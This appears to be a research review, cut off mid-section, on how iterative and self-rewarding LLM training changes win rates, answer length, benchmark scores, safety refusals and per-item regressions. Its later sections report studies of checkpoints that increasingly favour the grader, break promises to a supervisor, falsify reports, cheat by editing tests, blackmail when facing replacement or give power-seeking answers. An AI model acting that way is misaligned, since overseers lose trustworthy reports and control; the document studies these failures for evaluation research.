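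Judges seldom use a tie option consistently, though it ought to help when two answers are equally good. Han and Kim's judges could declare ties, but each did so in both orders on about 1% of pairs or fewer. When Xu and colleagues gave the option to GPT-4-Turbo, reasoning step by step about the close models, the share of comparisons with the same result after the answers were swapped fell from 71% to 61%. The number of prompts with inconsistent results rose from 47 to 92. When the researchers also counted averages near 50% as ties, adding the option instead lowered that number slightly, from 153 to 144.

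Fixed criteria may help more. When Feng, Wang and colleagues had judges write criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers, disagreement between the verdicts for the two answer orders fell by 16%. A developer could also keep the same criteria across successive versions, so that the standard doesn't change with each update.

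## Training runs measured at every iteration

Iterative training produces a series of checkpoints, each meant to improve on the one before. If wins over the previous version reflect general progress, the same checkpoints should also do better against a fixed baseline and on absolute benchmarks. Researchers can check this by measuring every iteration in all three ways.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 paper in which a model grades its own answers, reports all three kinds of measurement for a series of checkpoints, though its models are long out of date.

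### How the model trained itself

Yuan and colleagues began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 instructions with good human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer, and named the result M1. They fine-tuned a second copy on the human-written answers alone, to serve as a fixed baseline.

M1 then helped to train its successor in four steps:

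1. A separate model, which stayed the same throughout, wrote new prompts.
2. M1 wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. M1 graded each answer out of 5, adding points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It graded every answer three times, and the researchers took the average.
4. The researchers paired the answer that had the highest grade with the one that had the lowest, and trained M1 on these pairs.

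The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable and the rejected answer less probable, relative to a reference copy of the model. Training on M1's 3,964 pairs produced M2. M2 then went through the same steps, and training on its 6,942 pairs produced M3.

The team also used comparisons with the previous checkpoint to decide when to stop training. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and used Claude 2, another company's model, to compare each checkpoint's answers to 253 prompts with the previous one's. The final results come from a different judge, GPT-4, and a separate set of 256 test prompts, which limits the upward bias from selecting a checkpoint by its score (the winner's curse).

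### More wins, lower benchmark scores

GPT-4 saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its two verdicts disagreed. These are the main results:

| Measure | Starting baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses against previous version | | | 55.5% / 11.7% | 47.7% / 12.5% |
| Wins and losses against starting baseline | | 30.5% / 30.9% | 49.2% / 14.5% | 62.5% / 9.8% |
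| AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench score out of 10 | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Average answer length (characters) | | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.0% | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 85.2% | 85.0% | 84.3% | 83.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 50.7% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
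| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 34.4% | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 69.8% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.4% |

Every measure that used GPT-4 as a judge improved from M1 to M2 and again from M2 to M3. But of the nine benchmarks with fixed answers that the paper reports, seven had scores that fell at both iterations. The largest total loss was 5.8 percentage points, on an easier set of science questions.

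Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model broadly kept its abilities. They had expected little change or even some loss, because the training prompts had little to do with these tests. They also note that several tests, including ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, measure which of the given options the model assigns the highest probability, whereas the training shaped the answers it writes. This doesn't apply to GSM8K and Natural Questions, where the model has to write the answer itself. But both require an exact match, so a wordier model might lose points without being any less capable.

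The choice of reference also changes how the GSM8K result looks. M3 scored 7 points higher than the starting baseline, but 2.6 points lower than M1. A team that compared each version only with the baseline would have reported large gains in mathematics throughout and missed two small losses in a row. Comparing each version with the previous one is more informative here, provided that the team measures mathematics separately, because the overall win rates of M2 and M3 don't show the losses.

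The gains were uneven too. From M1 to M3, the MT-Bench score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17, while the score for the other categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. The model did not improve on AlpacaEval's questions about mathematics and logic. Yuan and colleagues think their method mainly taught the model to make better use of what it already knew.

The researchers also checked GPT-4's verdicts against their own. For 50 of the test prompts, three of them compared each version's answer with the baseline's, without knowing which was which, and the majority decided. Later versions had a larger advantage, as they did with GPT-4. With only 50 prompts, the 95% margin of error on each result could be as large as 14 percentage points. The human verdicts also can't show how much of the advantage came from length, since people may favour long answers too. M3's answers were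 more than twice as long as M1's, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have affected the results. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval came out later that year.

### Adding up the two steps

These figures can be used to test whether successive gains add up as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The calculation below uses the paper's percentages but does not appear in the paper.

With ties counted as half a win, M2's win rate against M1 is 71.9%, and M3's against M2 is 67.6%. These rates correspond to odds of 2.56 to 1 and 2.09 to 1, which multiply to 5.34 to 1, so M3 should win about 84% of comparisons with M1. M1 was level with the starting baseline, with a win rate of 49.8%, so M3 should also win about 84% of comparisons with the baseline. M3's measured win rate against the baseline was 76%.

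Sampling error could account for part of this gap. With 256 prompts, the measured rate has a 95% margin of about four points, and the prediction ranges from about 79% to 88%. If the errors in the four comparisons were independent, the gap of nearly eight points would have a margin of about six. The comparisons share the same prompts, which probably makes the margin smaller. The two steps therefore seem to overstate the total gain, though this is one training run of one model.

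Each step contributes to the excess. M2's results against M1 predict a 72% win rate over the baseline, but the measured rate was 67%. Starting from that 67%, M3's results against M2 predict 81%, but the measured rate was 76%. Leaving out ties widens the gap slightly, to about 95% predicted and 86% measured, so the treatment of ties isn't the cause.

One ordinary explanation is that training changes the answers to some prompts more than others. If every comparison ends in a tie on a fifth of the prompts, whichever versions are compared, and the Bradley-Terry model holds on the rest, the same two step results predict 82% instead of 84%. Another possibility is that each new version improved most in ways that were noticeable next to the version just before it.

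AlpacaEval gives a third estimate. M1 won 9.9% of its comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo and M3 won 20.4%, which implies that M3 would beat M1 about 70% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to the other two because AlpacaEval uses different prompts and a much stronger opponent. M3 is the preferred model in all three estimates, but the estimated size of the improvement varies.

### Answers that keep getting longer

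A self-rewarding model learns from its own grades, so even a slight preference for longer responses can compound from one iteration to the next.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a rule to counter this. For the preferred example, it takes the shortest answer whose grade is close to the highest, rather than always the highest-graded answer. For the rejected example, it takes the longest answer whose grade is close to the lowest. A parameter, ρ, sets how close the grade must be. If the grades for a prompt run from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.4, any answer graded 4.2 or above can be the preferred example, and any answer graded 3.8 or below can be the rejected one. With ρ at zero, the rule has no effect.

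In one experiment, the researchers took a single checkpoint of Llama 3 8B after three iterations and trained the fourth iteration with different values of ρ. The win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo:

| Checkpoint | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 3 | 34.6% | 34.9% | 1,967 |
| Iteration 4, ρ = 0 | 36.1% | 34.7% | 2,063 |
| Iteration 4, ρ = 0.1 | 35.4% | 35.5% | 2,005 |
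| Iteration 4, ρ = 0.3 | 32.0% | 35.8% | 1,806 |

By the ordinary win rate, training without the rule was the best option, and the strongest rule made the model worse than it was before. The length-controlled win rate reverses that order, though its differences are only about a point and could easily be due to chance. But the four-point spread in ordinary win rates shows how much a modest change in length can affect which candidate a team chooses for the next version.

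The same paper also provides evidence that iterative training can improve a model without making its answers much longer. With the full method and ρ set to 0.4 in the last round, the length-controlled win rate rose at every iteration, from 27.9% to 39.4%, while the average answer length rose from 1,949 to 2,003 characters.

The full method adds a step to improve the model's judging, in which it compares pairs of its own gradings and learns from the one it considers more accurate. Its agreement with GPT-4 improved, but it also became more lenient. After two iterations, the average grade it gave to answers from the original, unchanged Llama model had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. When two gradings had different scores, it chose the more generous one 63% of the time before this training and 98% of the time after one iteration. In the last two iterations, the researchers trained the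 model only to answer, not to judge. A developer who used such a model to compare successive versions would be changing the judge at every update.

Other teams have found the same growth in length with a separate reward model, a model trained to predict which answer people would prefer. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that iterative training raised models' scores but lengthened their answers more than a single round did. The source of the training examples also affected length. Mistral 7B's answers averaged 1,623 characters after one round of training on other models' answers, and 2,198 after training on its own. Its win rate was 8.8 points higher in the second case, but this advantage shrank to 2.9 points in the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for answer length.

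Shen and colleagues suspect the cause is the similarity between a model's answers. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the preferred and rejected answers scored 0.86 if they came from the same model and 0.64 if they came from different ones. A reward model has trouble ranking answers that are so close, yet DPO still pushes their probabilities apart. Their method gives a pair more weight when the reference copy already gives the preferred answer a higher probability, which tends to favour shorter answers. It scored better at the same length. They also found that stronger starting models generally had less trouble with length.

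Answers can also get longer when a model revises them without further training. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Recursive Thinking of LLMs*, trained Llama 3 8B to criticise and rewrite its own work. The first round of rewriting raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 37.0% to 49.2% and the length-controlled rate from 36.2% to 39.1%. The second round raised the ordinary win rate to 50.8%, but the length-controlled rate fell to 35.5%, slightly below its level before any rewriting. The average answer had grown from 2,179 characters to 2,963.

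The team later trained a related model to prefer concise answers when they were also better. The update shortened the average answer by about a quarter. The ordinary win rate fell from 51.0% to 49.0%, but the length-controlled rate rose from 42.5% to 51.4%. A rule that accepts only updates with a higher ordinary win rate would have rejected this update. Length control has limits, but a rise of about nine points is hard to dismiss.

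### Losing the ability to rhyme

A model can also lose a particular skill while its overall results improve. In their 2023 paper on Llama 2, Meta's developers describe training each of the first few versions of their chat model on the best answers sampled from the version before it. The model kept improving overall, but the developers noticed from reading its answers that the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. They then added the best answers from all earlier iterations to the training data and report that this solved the problem, though they give no figures.

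Rhyming poems probably make up a small share of any general test set. If 1% of prompts ask for a rhyming poem and the new version loses on all of them, its overall win rate is half a percentage point lower than if it had kept the skill. A test with 500 prompts is far too small to detect that difference.

### Higher accuracy, less variety

In the Llama 2 case the loss was in one kind of task. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, looked for broader losses in models that were learning to solve problems with known answers. They trained three open models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They compared three methods:

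- Iterative supervised fine-tuning trains the model on its own correct solutions.
- Iterative DPO trains it on pairs made up of one correct and one incorrect solution.
- A mixed method alternates between the two.

Accuracy on the first attempt generally rose for four or five iterations and then levelled off or dipped. On GSM8K, for example, Mistral 7B scored 61.8% after its initial fine-tuning, and its best iteration reached 68.9% with supervised fine-tuning, 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with the mixed method.

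To test whether later versions could solve problems that had been beyond the first, the researchers took the problems that a later version of Mistral solved and the first version did not, and let the first version try each one up to 64 times. It solved nearly all of them at least once. The researchers conclude that training mostly made the model better at choosing correct answers that it could already produce. This evidence is weak for the general knowledge test, because its questions are multiple choice and 64 guesses would usually include the right option. It is stronger for mathematics and programming, where a lucky guess is less likely.

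Solutions became less varied over the iterations with all three methods. For each problem, Wu and colleagues sampled 50 solutions and measured how much they differed in wording, in meaning and, for mathematics, in the equations they used. All three measures declined, among both correct and incorrect solutions. A comparison with the previous version usually can't detect this, because the judge sees only one answer from each version to each prompt and can't tell whether a version would give almost the same answer every time. The loss of variety may not matter to someone who wants an equation solved, but it probably would matter to someone who asks for ten story ideas.

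The methods differed in how well their gains carried over to new problems. After training on GSM8K, the researchers tested each version on harder algebra questions from another benchmark, which sorts them into five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell with iterative supervised fine-tuning and with the mixed method. With iterative DPO it rose, but the gap between easy and hard questions grew. They measured that gap as:

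(accuracy at level 1 − accuracy at level 5) / accuracy at level 1

Wu and colleagues infer from the wider gap that DPO improved the model on easy problems at the expense of hard ones, but the gap can also widen when the model improves only on easy problems. If accuracy at level 1 rises from 40% to 50% while accuracy at level 5 stays at 10%, the measure rises from 0.75 to 0.80.

### Collecting new feedback at each iteration

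Repeated training can also correct errors if each iteration brings new information about what people want. This matters most for over-optimisation, in which a model learns to exploit mistakes in its reward model, so its scores keep rising while its answers stop improving or get worse.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. At each iteration, the current language model answered 1,000 prompts, and the large model provided preferences between pairs of answers. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on those preferences, then trained the language model on the small model's scores. Because they had the true scores throughout, they could see when the small model's scores diverged from them. They ran four iterations and repeated most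 settings eight times.

With the best settings, over-optimisation shrank from one iteration to the next. In the first iteration, the true score collapsed once the language model had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth, the true score held up much better, and the small reward model's scores were closer to the true ones. The improvement slowed after about three iterations, and some over-optimisation remained.

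Two choices made a large difference. Training the reward model on the preferences from all the iterations so far worked better than using only the latest ones, which fits Meta's experience with rhyme. Restarting every iteration from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable option. When the researchers continued from the latest version instead, each iteration began further from the original, and the model failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth iteration, even though the reward model had new data each time.

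Both self-rewarding studies continued from the latest version, which was the riskier choice in the simulation. Their models still improved, but the studies used a different training method and much larger models than the simulation's 410-million-parameter language model. The simulation also treated its rater as correct by definition. New feedback can fix a reward model's misunderstanding of what raters prefer, but if the raters favour long or flattering answers, each iteration will teach the reward model that preference more accurately.

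### Iterations that make the model worse

More recent experiments show that scores don't always rise from one iteration to the next. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the self-rewarding procedure with Llama 3.1 8B and also tried rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on the answers it graded highest. GPT-4o judged the results on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, with an older GPT-4 model as the fixed baseline in each test.

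| | Start | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding: AlpacaEval win rate | 6.0% | 11.0% | 15.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |
| Self-rewarding: Arena-Hard score | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Self-rewarding: average length | 1,324 | 1,567 | 1,789 | 1,865 | 1,882 |
| Rejection sampling: AlpacaEval win rate | 6.0% | 6.7% | 7.3% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Rejection sampling: Arena-Hard score | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
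| Rejection sampling: average length | 1,324 | 1,385 | 1,406 | 1,451 | 1,487 |

The average lengths are for AlpacaEval. With self-rewarding, the small drop on Arena-Hard at the last iteration is within the margin of error of about 1.3 points. Rejection sampling shows a clearer decline, since the final version did worse than the starting model on both tests. Its answers still became longer at every iteration, so longer answers don't guarantee a higher win rate.

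In the self-rewarding run, every iteration scored higher than the starting model on four benchmarks with known answers, covering science, mathematics, truthfulness and programming. GSM8K accuracy, for instance, rose from 53.0% to 55.0%. The method therefore does not always lead to the benchmark losses reported in the original 2024 paper.

Wang and colleagues argue that the gains shrink because the model's worst answers improve along with its best, which makes the two answers in each training pair more alike. In their run, the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers fell by a factor of nine. When the answers are nearly the same, DPO's push towards one and its push away from the other almost cancel, so the model learns little.

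To fix this, they also sample answers to each prompt from the original model, and use the worst of these as the rejected example if it is graded lower than the current model's worst answer. With this change alone, the length-controlled win rate after four iterations was 25.7%, compared with 19.9% for ordinary self-rewarding. A fixed early version can therefore be useful in training as well as in testing.

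Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, illustrate more recent practice. They trained Llama 3 8B for three iterations, repeated every setting three times, and compared the final versions with the starting model on four measures. One of the methods, INPO, trains each version to win against the current one and doesn't assume that preferences fit a single scale. These are its average results with different step sizes, which control how far each update moves the model:

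| INPO setting | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.8% | 6.64 | 36.4% |
| Default step size | 53.7% | 6.99 | 50.8% |
| Twice the default | 52.1% | 6.92 | 48.6% |
| Four times the default | 46.3% | 6.47 | 38.7% |
| Eight times the default | 30.2% | 5.38 | 17.7% |

GPT-4o-mini judged the AlpacaEval comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo, which provided the fourth measure, ranked the settings in the same order. At the largest step size, the model ended up worse than it started on all four measures in all three runs, although every update was meant to make it win more comparisons. At four times the default step size, the AlpacaEval win rate was 11 points above the starting model's, but the MT-Bench score was slightly below the starting model's.

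Arena-Hard results also varied between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points at the default step size and 5.4 at the largest. Two versions trained in exactly the same way could therefore differ by several points, and a team with only one run of each might mistake the difference for progress.

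## Changes in safety behaviour across repeated training

Researchers tracked helpfulness and general ability in most of the training runs described so far. A model can keep its scores on both and still become more willing to help with dangerous requests, so safety needs its own tests at each iteration. Several teams ran such tests in 2025 and 2026 and found that safety fell in some runs and rose in others.

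### Large safety losses with steady ordinary scores

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports the steepest fall. It studies self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a prompt plus extra text, such as feedback or an instruction, while the student sees only the prompt. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. In the recursive version, the updated student becomes the teacher for the next update.

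The researchers trained two open models, Phi-4 14B and Qwen3 14B, each on its own answers to 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models had refused or answered safely. The extra text was harmless. When the researchers showed it to the original models, compliance with harmful requests stayed about the same or fell. A control run used extra text that told the model to refuse.

The team then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that included none of the training prompts. In the strongest case, compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. In the control run, compliance fell or stayed about the same. Accuracy did not fall on the GSM8K mathematics problems or on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a length limit.

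A more realistic version replaced the fixed text with feedback from a simulated user. The researchers had instructed this user to accept refusals and never press for an answer, but Qwen3's compliance still rose, to as much as 64%. Training on randomly chosen harmless prompts did not raise compliance, although the team found other harmless prompts that did.

The headline figures come from the worst usable checkpoint in each run. The researchers discarded checkpoints that gave broken text in more than 5% of answers, then picked the one that did worst on a held-out set of safety questions. The figures therefore show how far safety can fall, which may be further than it usually does. They are averages over three random seeds, but on the mathematics and instruction tests the seeds changed only how the trained model sampled its answers. Those averages therefore don't show how much the results would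 differ between training runs.

All the safety tests in this study were absolute benchmarks, and no judge compared the versions' answers. The results show a loss that a general preference test could miss, but they do not show that one did miss it. Like the lost skill at rhyming, such a loss would barely move the overall win rate if few of the test's prompts were harmful requests. But if every prompt were a harmful request, and Qwen3's whole change from 31% to 97% happened in a single update, a judge who always preferred a refusal would give the new version a win rate of 17%. Comparison with the previous version can therefore detect this kind of loss if the test includes enough harmful requests.

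### Why the changing teacher matters

Compliance did not rise when the researchers froze the teacher at the original model, or when they simply fine-tuned the original model on the 20 safe answers. The loss of safety behaviour depended on a teacher that changed with every update, much as small permitted losses add up when the reference model keeps changing.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' initial hypothesis is that the extra text slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities and that each update amplifies the shift. They measured how far Qwen3 had moved from the original at each position in its answers. The difference grew during training and was largest in the first few words, where a refusal usually begins. They don't yet know which kinds of extra text cause the problem.

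The effect was stronger in larger models. Across six sizes of Qwen3, compliance fell slightly in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and rose by 64 points in the largest tested (32 billion). The researchers think larger models respond more strongly to the extra text, which gives the student more to copy.

### Gradual losses during training on other tasks

Safety can also decline when the training has nothing to do with harmful requests. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, trained three small open models with two methods in which a model learns from tasks it generates itself and is rewarded only for its performance on them. Over 500 training steps, the models' refusal rates on harmful requests fell from 96–99% to 70–75%.

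Even with a safety benchmark, comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints could miss this decline. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the average drop between neighbours would be about half a percentage point, or two to three of the test's 520 requests, compared with a drop of about 25 points from the starting model.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that safety declined in every model they tested that had trained on self-generated data. They also followed two models through 200 steps of Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them. Safety declined gradually. Both were base models, so this result is weaker evidence about finished assistants.

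An assistant can become less safe without further training. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent store strategies from its past work over three rounds, then gave it those strategies while it handled requests for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The model's weights never changed, so comparing checkpoints would have shown no difference.

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the starting model as a fixed reference during training. They identified internal features, less than 2% of the total, that strongly affect refusals. They added a training penalty for moving those features away from their values in the starting model and left the rest free to change. They report that this preserved safety better than an added safety reward did, with little loss of ability.

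### Later checkpoints that side with the grader

The studies above assume that a safety test shows how a model would behave outside the test. That assumption is weaker if training teaches the model to do whatever earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training or testing.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. From each checkpoint, the team made pairs of copies and trained them on invented documents, such as fake news articles and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the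 researchers calculated:

grader gap = share using double quotes when the grader rewards them − share using double quotes when users prefer them

If the shares are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A copy that followed users instead would have a negative gap.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, covers three such choices of coding style and 14 coding tests. On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more, whether the opposing preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents gave two of these other parties opposing preferences, the gap changed much less during training. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents.

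The team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could not finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The checkpoints rank in opposite orders in the two rows. When the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty, the later checkpoint broke fewer promises than the earlier one, which a developer could record as progress, but when they described it as rewarding finishing the task, the later checkpoint broke more than twice as many. In a second test, in which the model could falsify reports, the gap between conditions was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

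This matters when developers use the same grader, or a similar one, both to train a model and to measure its progress. A later version may win more comparisons because it has become better at producing what the grader rewards, while its behaviour without a grader stays the same or gets worse. Using a fixed baseline or an absolute benchmark instead would not solve this, since the model may respond to those graders in the same way. Højmark and colleagues warn that a good score may then no longer distinguish an aligned model from one that will behave badly in new situations.

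The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Of the four main coding tests, two showed a clear increase in the grader gap and two gave mixed results. Training on the documents may also have changed the copies in unintended ways. One check supports the method, though. Another organisation had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

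### Self-judged training that improved safety

A model can judge its own training without becoming less safe. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 3.6-27B a model specification, a document describing how it should behave and why. The model used it to write pairs of training tasks that differed in one important fact, such as whether someone had authorised an action. It also wrote the marking criteria, checked the tasks and rejected pairs it already handled perfectly.

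The researchers then trained the model in two separate ways. One version learned from the best of 16 answers to each task, as judged by the model itself. The other used reinforcement learning, with the model's own scores as the reward. Both rewards combined the criteria for the particular task with the general specification. The tests below came from other researchers:

| Measure | Original | Best-answer training | Reinforcement learning |
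|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm: score on harmful tasks (lower is safer) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| AgentHarm: score on harmless tasks | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Agentic Misalignment: unethical actions | 79.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| InstrumentalEval: power-seeking answers | 56.6% | 19.7% | 28.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond: difficult science questions | 85.2% | 82.0% | 84.2% |
| MMLU-Pro: exam questions | 86.8% | 84.7% | 87.0% |

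Agentic Misalignment places an email assistant in situations where it faces replacement and could use blackmail, leaks or lethal actions. All the training tasks were single exchanges, whereas this test and AgentHarm involve a series of actions, so the improvement carried over to a different kind of task. Best-answer training lowered scores on the science and exam questions by two to three points.

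Outside tests matter here because the model had written its own training criteria. The review *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that tests a system writes for itself can favour its revised version even when that version does worse on protected tests.

The results depended heavily on the reward. When the researchers rewarded only agreement with the specification, the AgentHarm score on harmful tasks rose to 26.7, worse than the original model's. Rewarding only the task criteria lowered it to 16.1 but barely improved results on Agentic Misalignment. The content of the specification also mattered. A version that covered only safety reduced misbehaviour the most, but the score on harmless tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8.

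The gains also depended on whether the model used step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning turned off, the version from best-answer training took unethical actions in 38.4% of the Agentic Misalignment cases, up from 3.8% with it on but still far below the original model's 84.0% with reasoning off. Zhang and colleagues add that models may recognise alignment tests, and that this kind of training could reinforce any flaws in the specification.

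SIGMA ran for only one round, so the previous version and the original were the same model, and the experiment can't show whether the improvement would continue, stop or reverse over several rounds.

### A proposed limit on drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose stopping a series of improvements once a model's answers have moved too far from those of the initial model. They chose the initial model as the reference because comparisons between neighbouring cycles can hide a long-term change. Their Goal Drift Index combines four differences, each meant to run from 0 to 1:

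index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution of answers + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

The process stops if the index passes a threshold (0.44 in the main experiments), if an answer breaks all of its set rules, or if the estimated risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high.

The researchers tried this with Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness, for up to 20 cycles each. Quality scores rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness, and the average index in each area was between 0.32 and 0.35. The programming and mathematics answers broke none of the rules, but the truthfulness answers had 170 violations, including 91 fabrications.

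These results are weak evidence that the limit protects safety. The "improvement" came from prompting the model to revise its answers, so the experiment did not test repeated training. It included no harmful requests and no comparison run without the limits. The team set the threshold using only 18 tasks. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

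The index measures change, whether good or bad. A complete change of format would add 0.21, almost half the threshold, even if the content stayed the same. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in medical advice would barely affect any of the index's four parts. In the truthfulness tasks, the separate rule checks found the fabrications while the average index stayed below the threshold. A developer could use such an index to choose answers for closer inspection, but would still need to test safety directly.

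### What separates the runs that improve

The training goal explains the difference better than self-judging does, since SIGMA's model judged itself and still became safer. Refusals declined when Liu and colleagues rewarded only task performance, while safety improved when Zhang and colleagues rewarded safe behaviour. But a safety goal is not enough on its own, because rewarding only agreement with the specification made one safety result worse.

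A fixed reference during training also seems to help. The frozen-teacher run is the best evidence for this, because the researchers kept the training method the same and varied whether the teacher was updated. Liu and colleagues' anchored features and SIGMA's unchanging specification are consistent with it, as is the earlier finding by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi that restarting each iteration from the original model was the most reliable option. However, a frozen teacher limits the student to what the original model could already do with the extra text.

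Comparisons between the studies are less certain because they used different models, training methods and safety tests. The runs that got worse also went through many successive updates from a changing model, whereas SIGMA had only one round of self-generated tasks. Running SIGMA for several more rounds, and testing each version against both its predecessor and the original on outside safety tests, would show whether its gains last.

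## Answer-by-answer comparisons of old and new versions

A model's average score can rise while many of its individual answers get worse. When questions have known answers, a team can find these losses by checking both versions' answers to each question. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a question that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong.

### Gains and losses behind one score

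Suppose both versions answer 1,000 questions and accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. The results might look like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 620 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 130 | 170 |

The new version correctly answered 130 items that the old version got wrong, but missed 80 that the old version got right, for a net gain of 50 correct answers. Like a win rate, the change in accuracy reflects only the net difference, so it would have been the same if the new version had corrected 50 answers and made no new errors.

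Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on image classifiers, divides the number of flips by the total number of items, which gives 80/1,000, or 8%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of items the old version got right, which gives 80/700, or 11.4%. The higher figure is probably closer to what existing users notice, since they tend to rely on a model for things it does well.

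A version that makes few errors can't have many negative flips, so flip rates are hard to compare between models of different accuracy. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore also divides the number of negative flips by the number of errors the new version makes. In this example, 80 of the new version's 250 errors, or 32%, are ones the old version didn't make.

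### More losses when accuracy barely changes

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, measured negative flips in four updates of small open models, all now old: Llama 1 to 2, Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5, Phi 1 to 1.5 and Phi 1.5 to 2. For each version, they trained adapters, small sets of added weights that fit a model to a particular task. The tasks were choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag), answering commonsense questions (PIQA), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and summarising chats (SAMSum).

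On the three tasks with correct answers, 2.0% to 11.6% of all items were negative flips. For summaries, the range was 33% to 55%, but the researchers counted any drop in similarity to a reference text, however small, as a negative flip.

Flips were more common when the overall gain was small. The last column below is calculated from the paper's other figures:

| Update and task | Accuracy | Flips as share of all items | Flips as share of items the old version got right |
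|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.7% to 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, HellaSwag | 32.4% to 69.8% | 2.5% | 8% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 30.0% to 48.2% | 5.9% | 20% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 3.4% to 30.0% | 2.0% | 59% |

After the Llama update, about a tenth of the answers on HellaSwag went from right to wrong and another tenth went from wrong to right, so overall accuracy barely changed.

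Part of the pattern arises because a weak model has few correct answers to lose. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the mathematics problems, and Phi 1.5 got more than half of those wrong. Of the 12 combinations of update and task with correct answers, this one has the lowest flip rate as a share of all items and the highest as a share of items the old model got right. Some of Phi 1's correct answers may have been luck.

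### Training a new version to keep its predecessor's right answers

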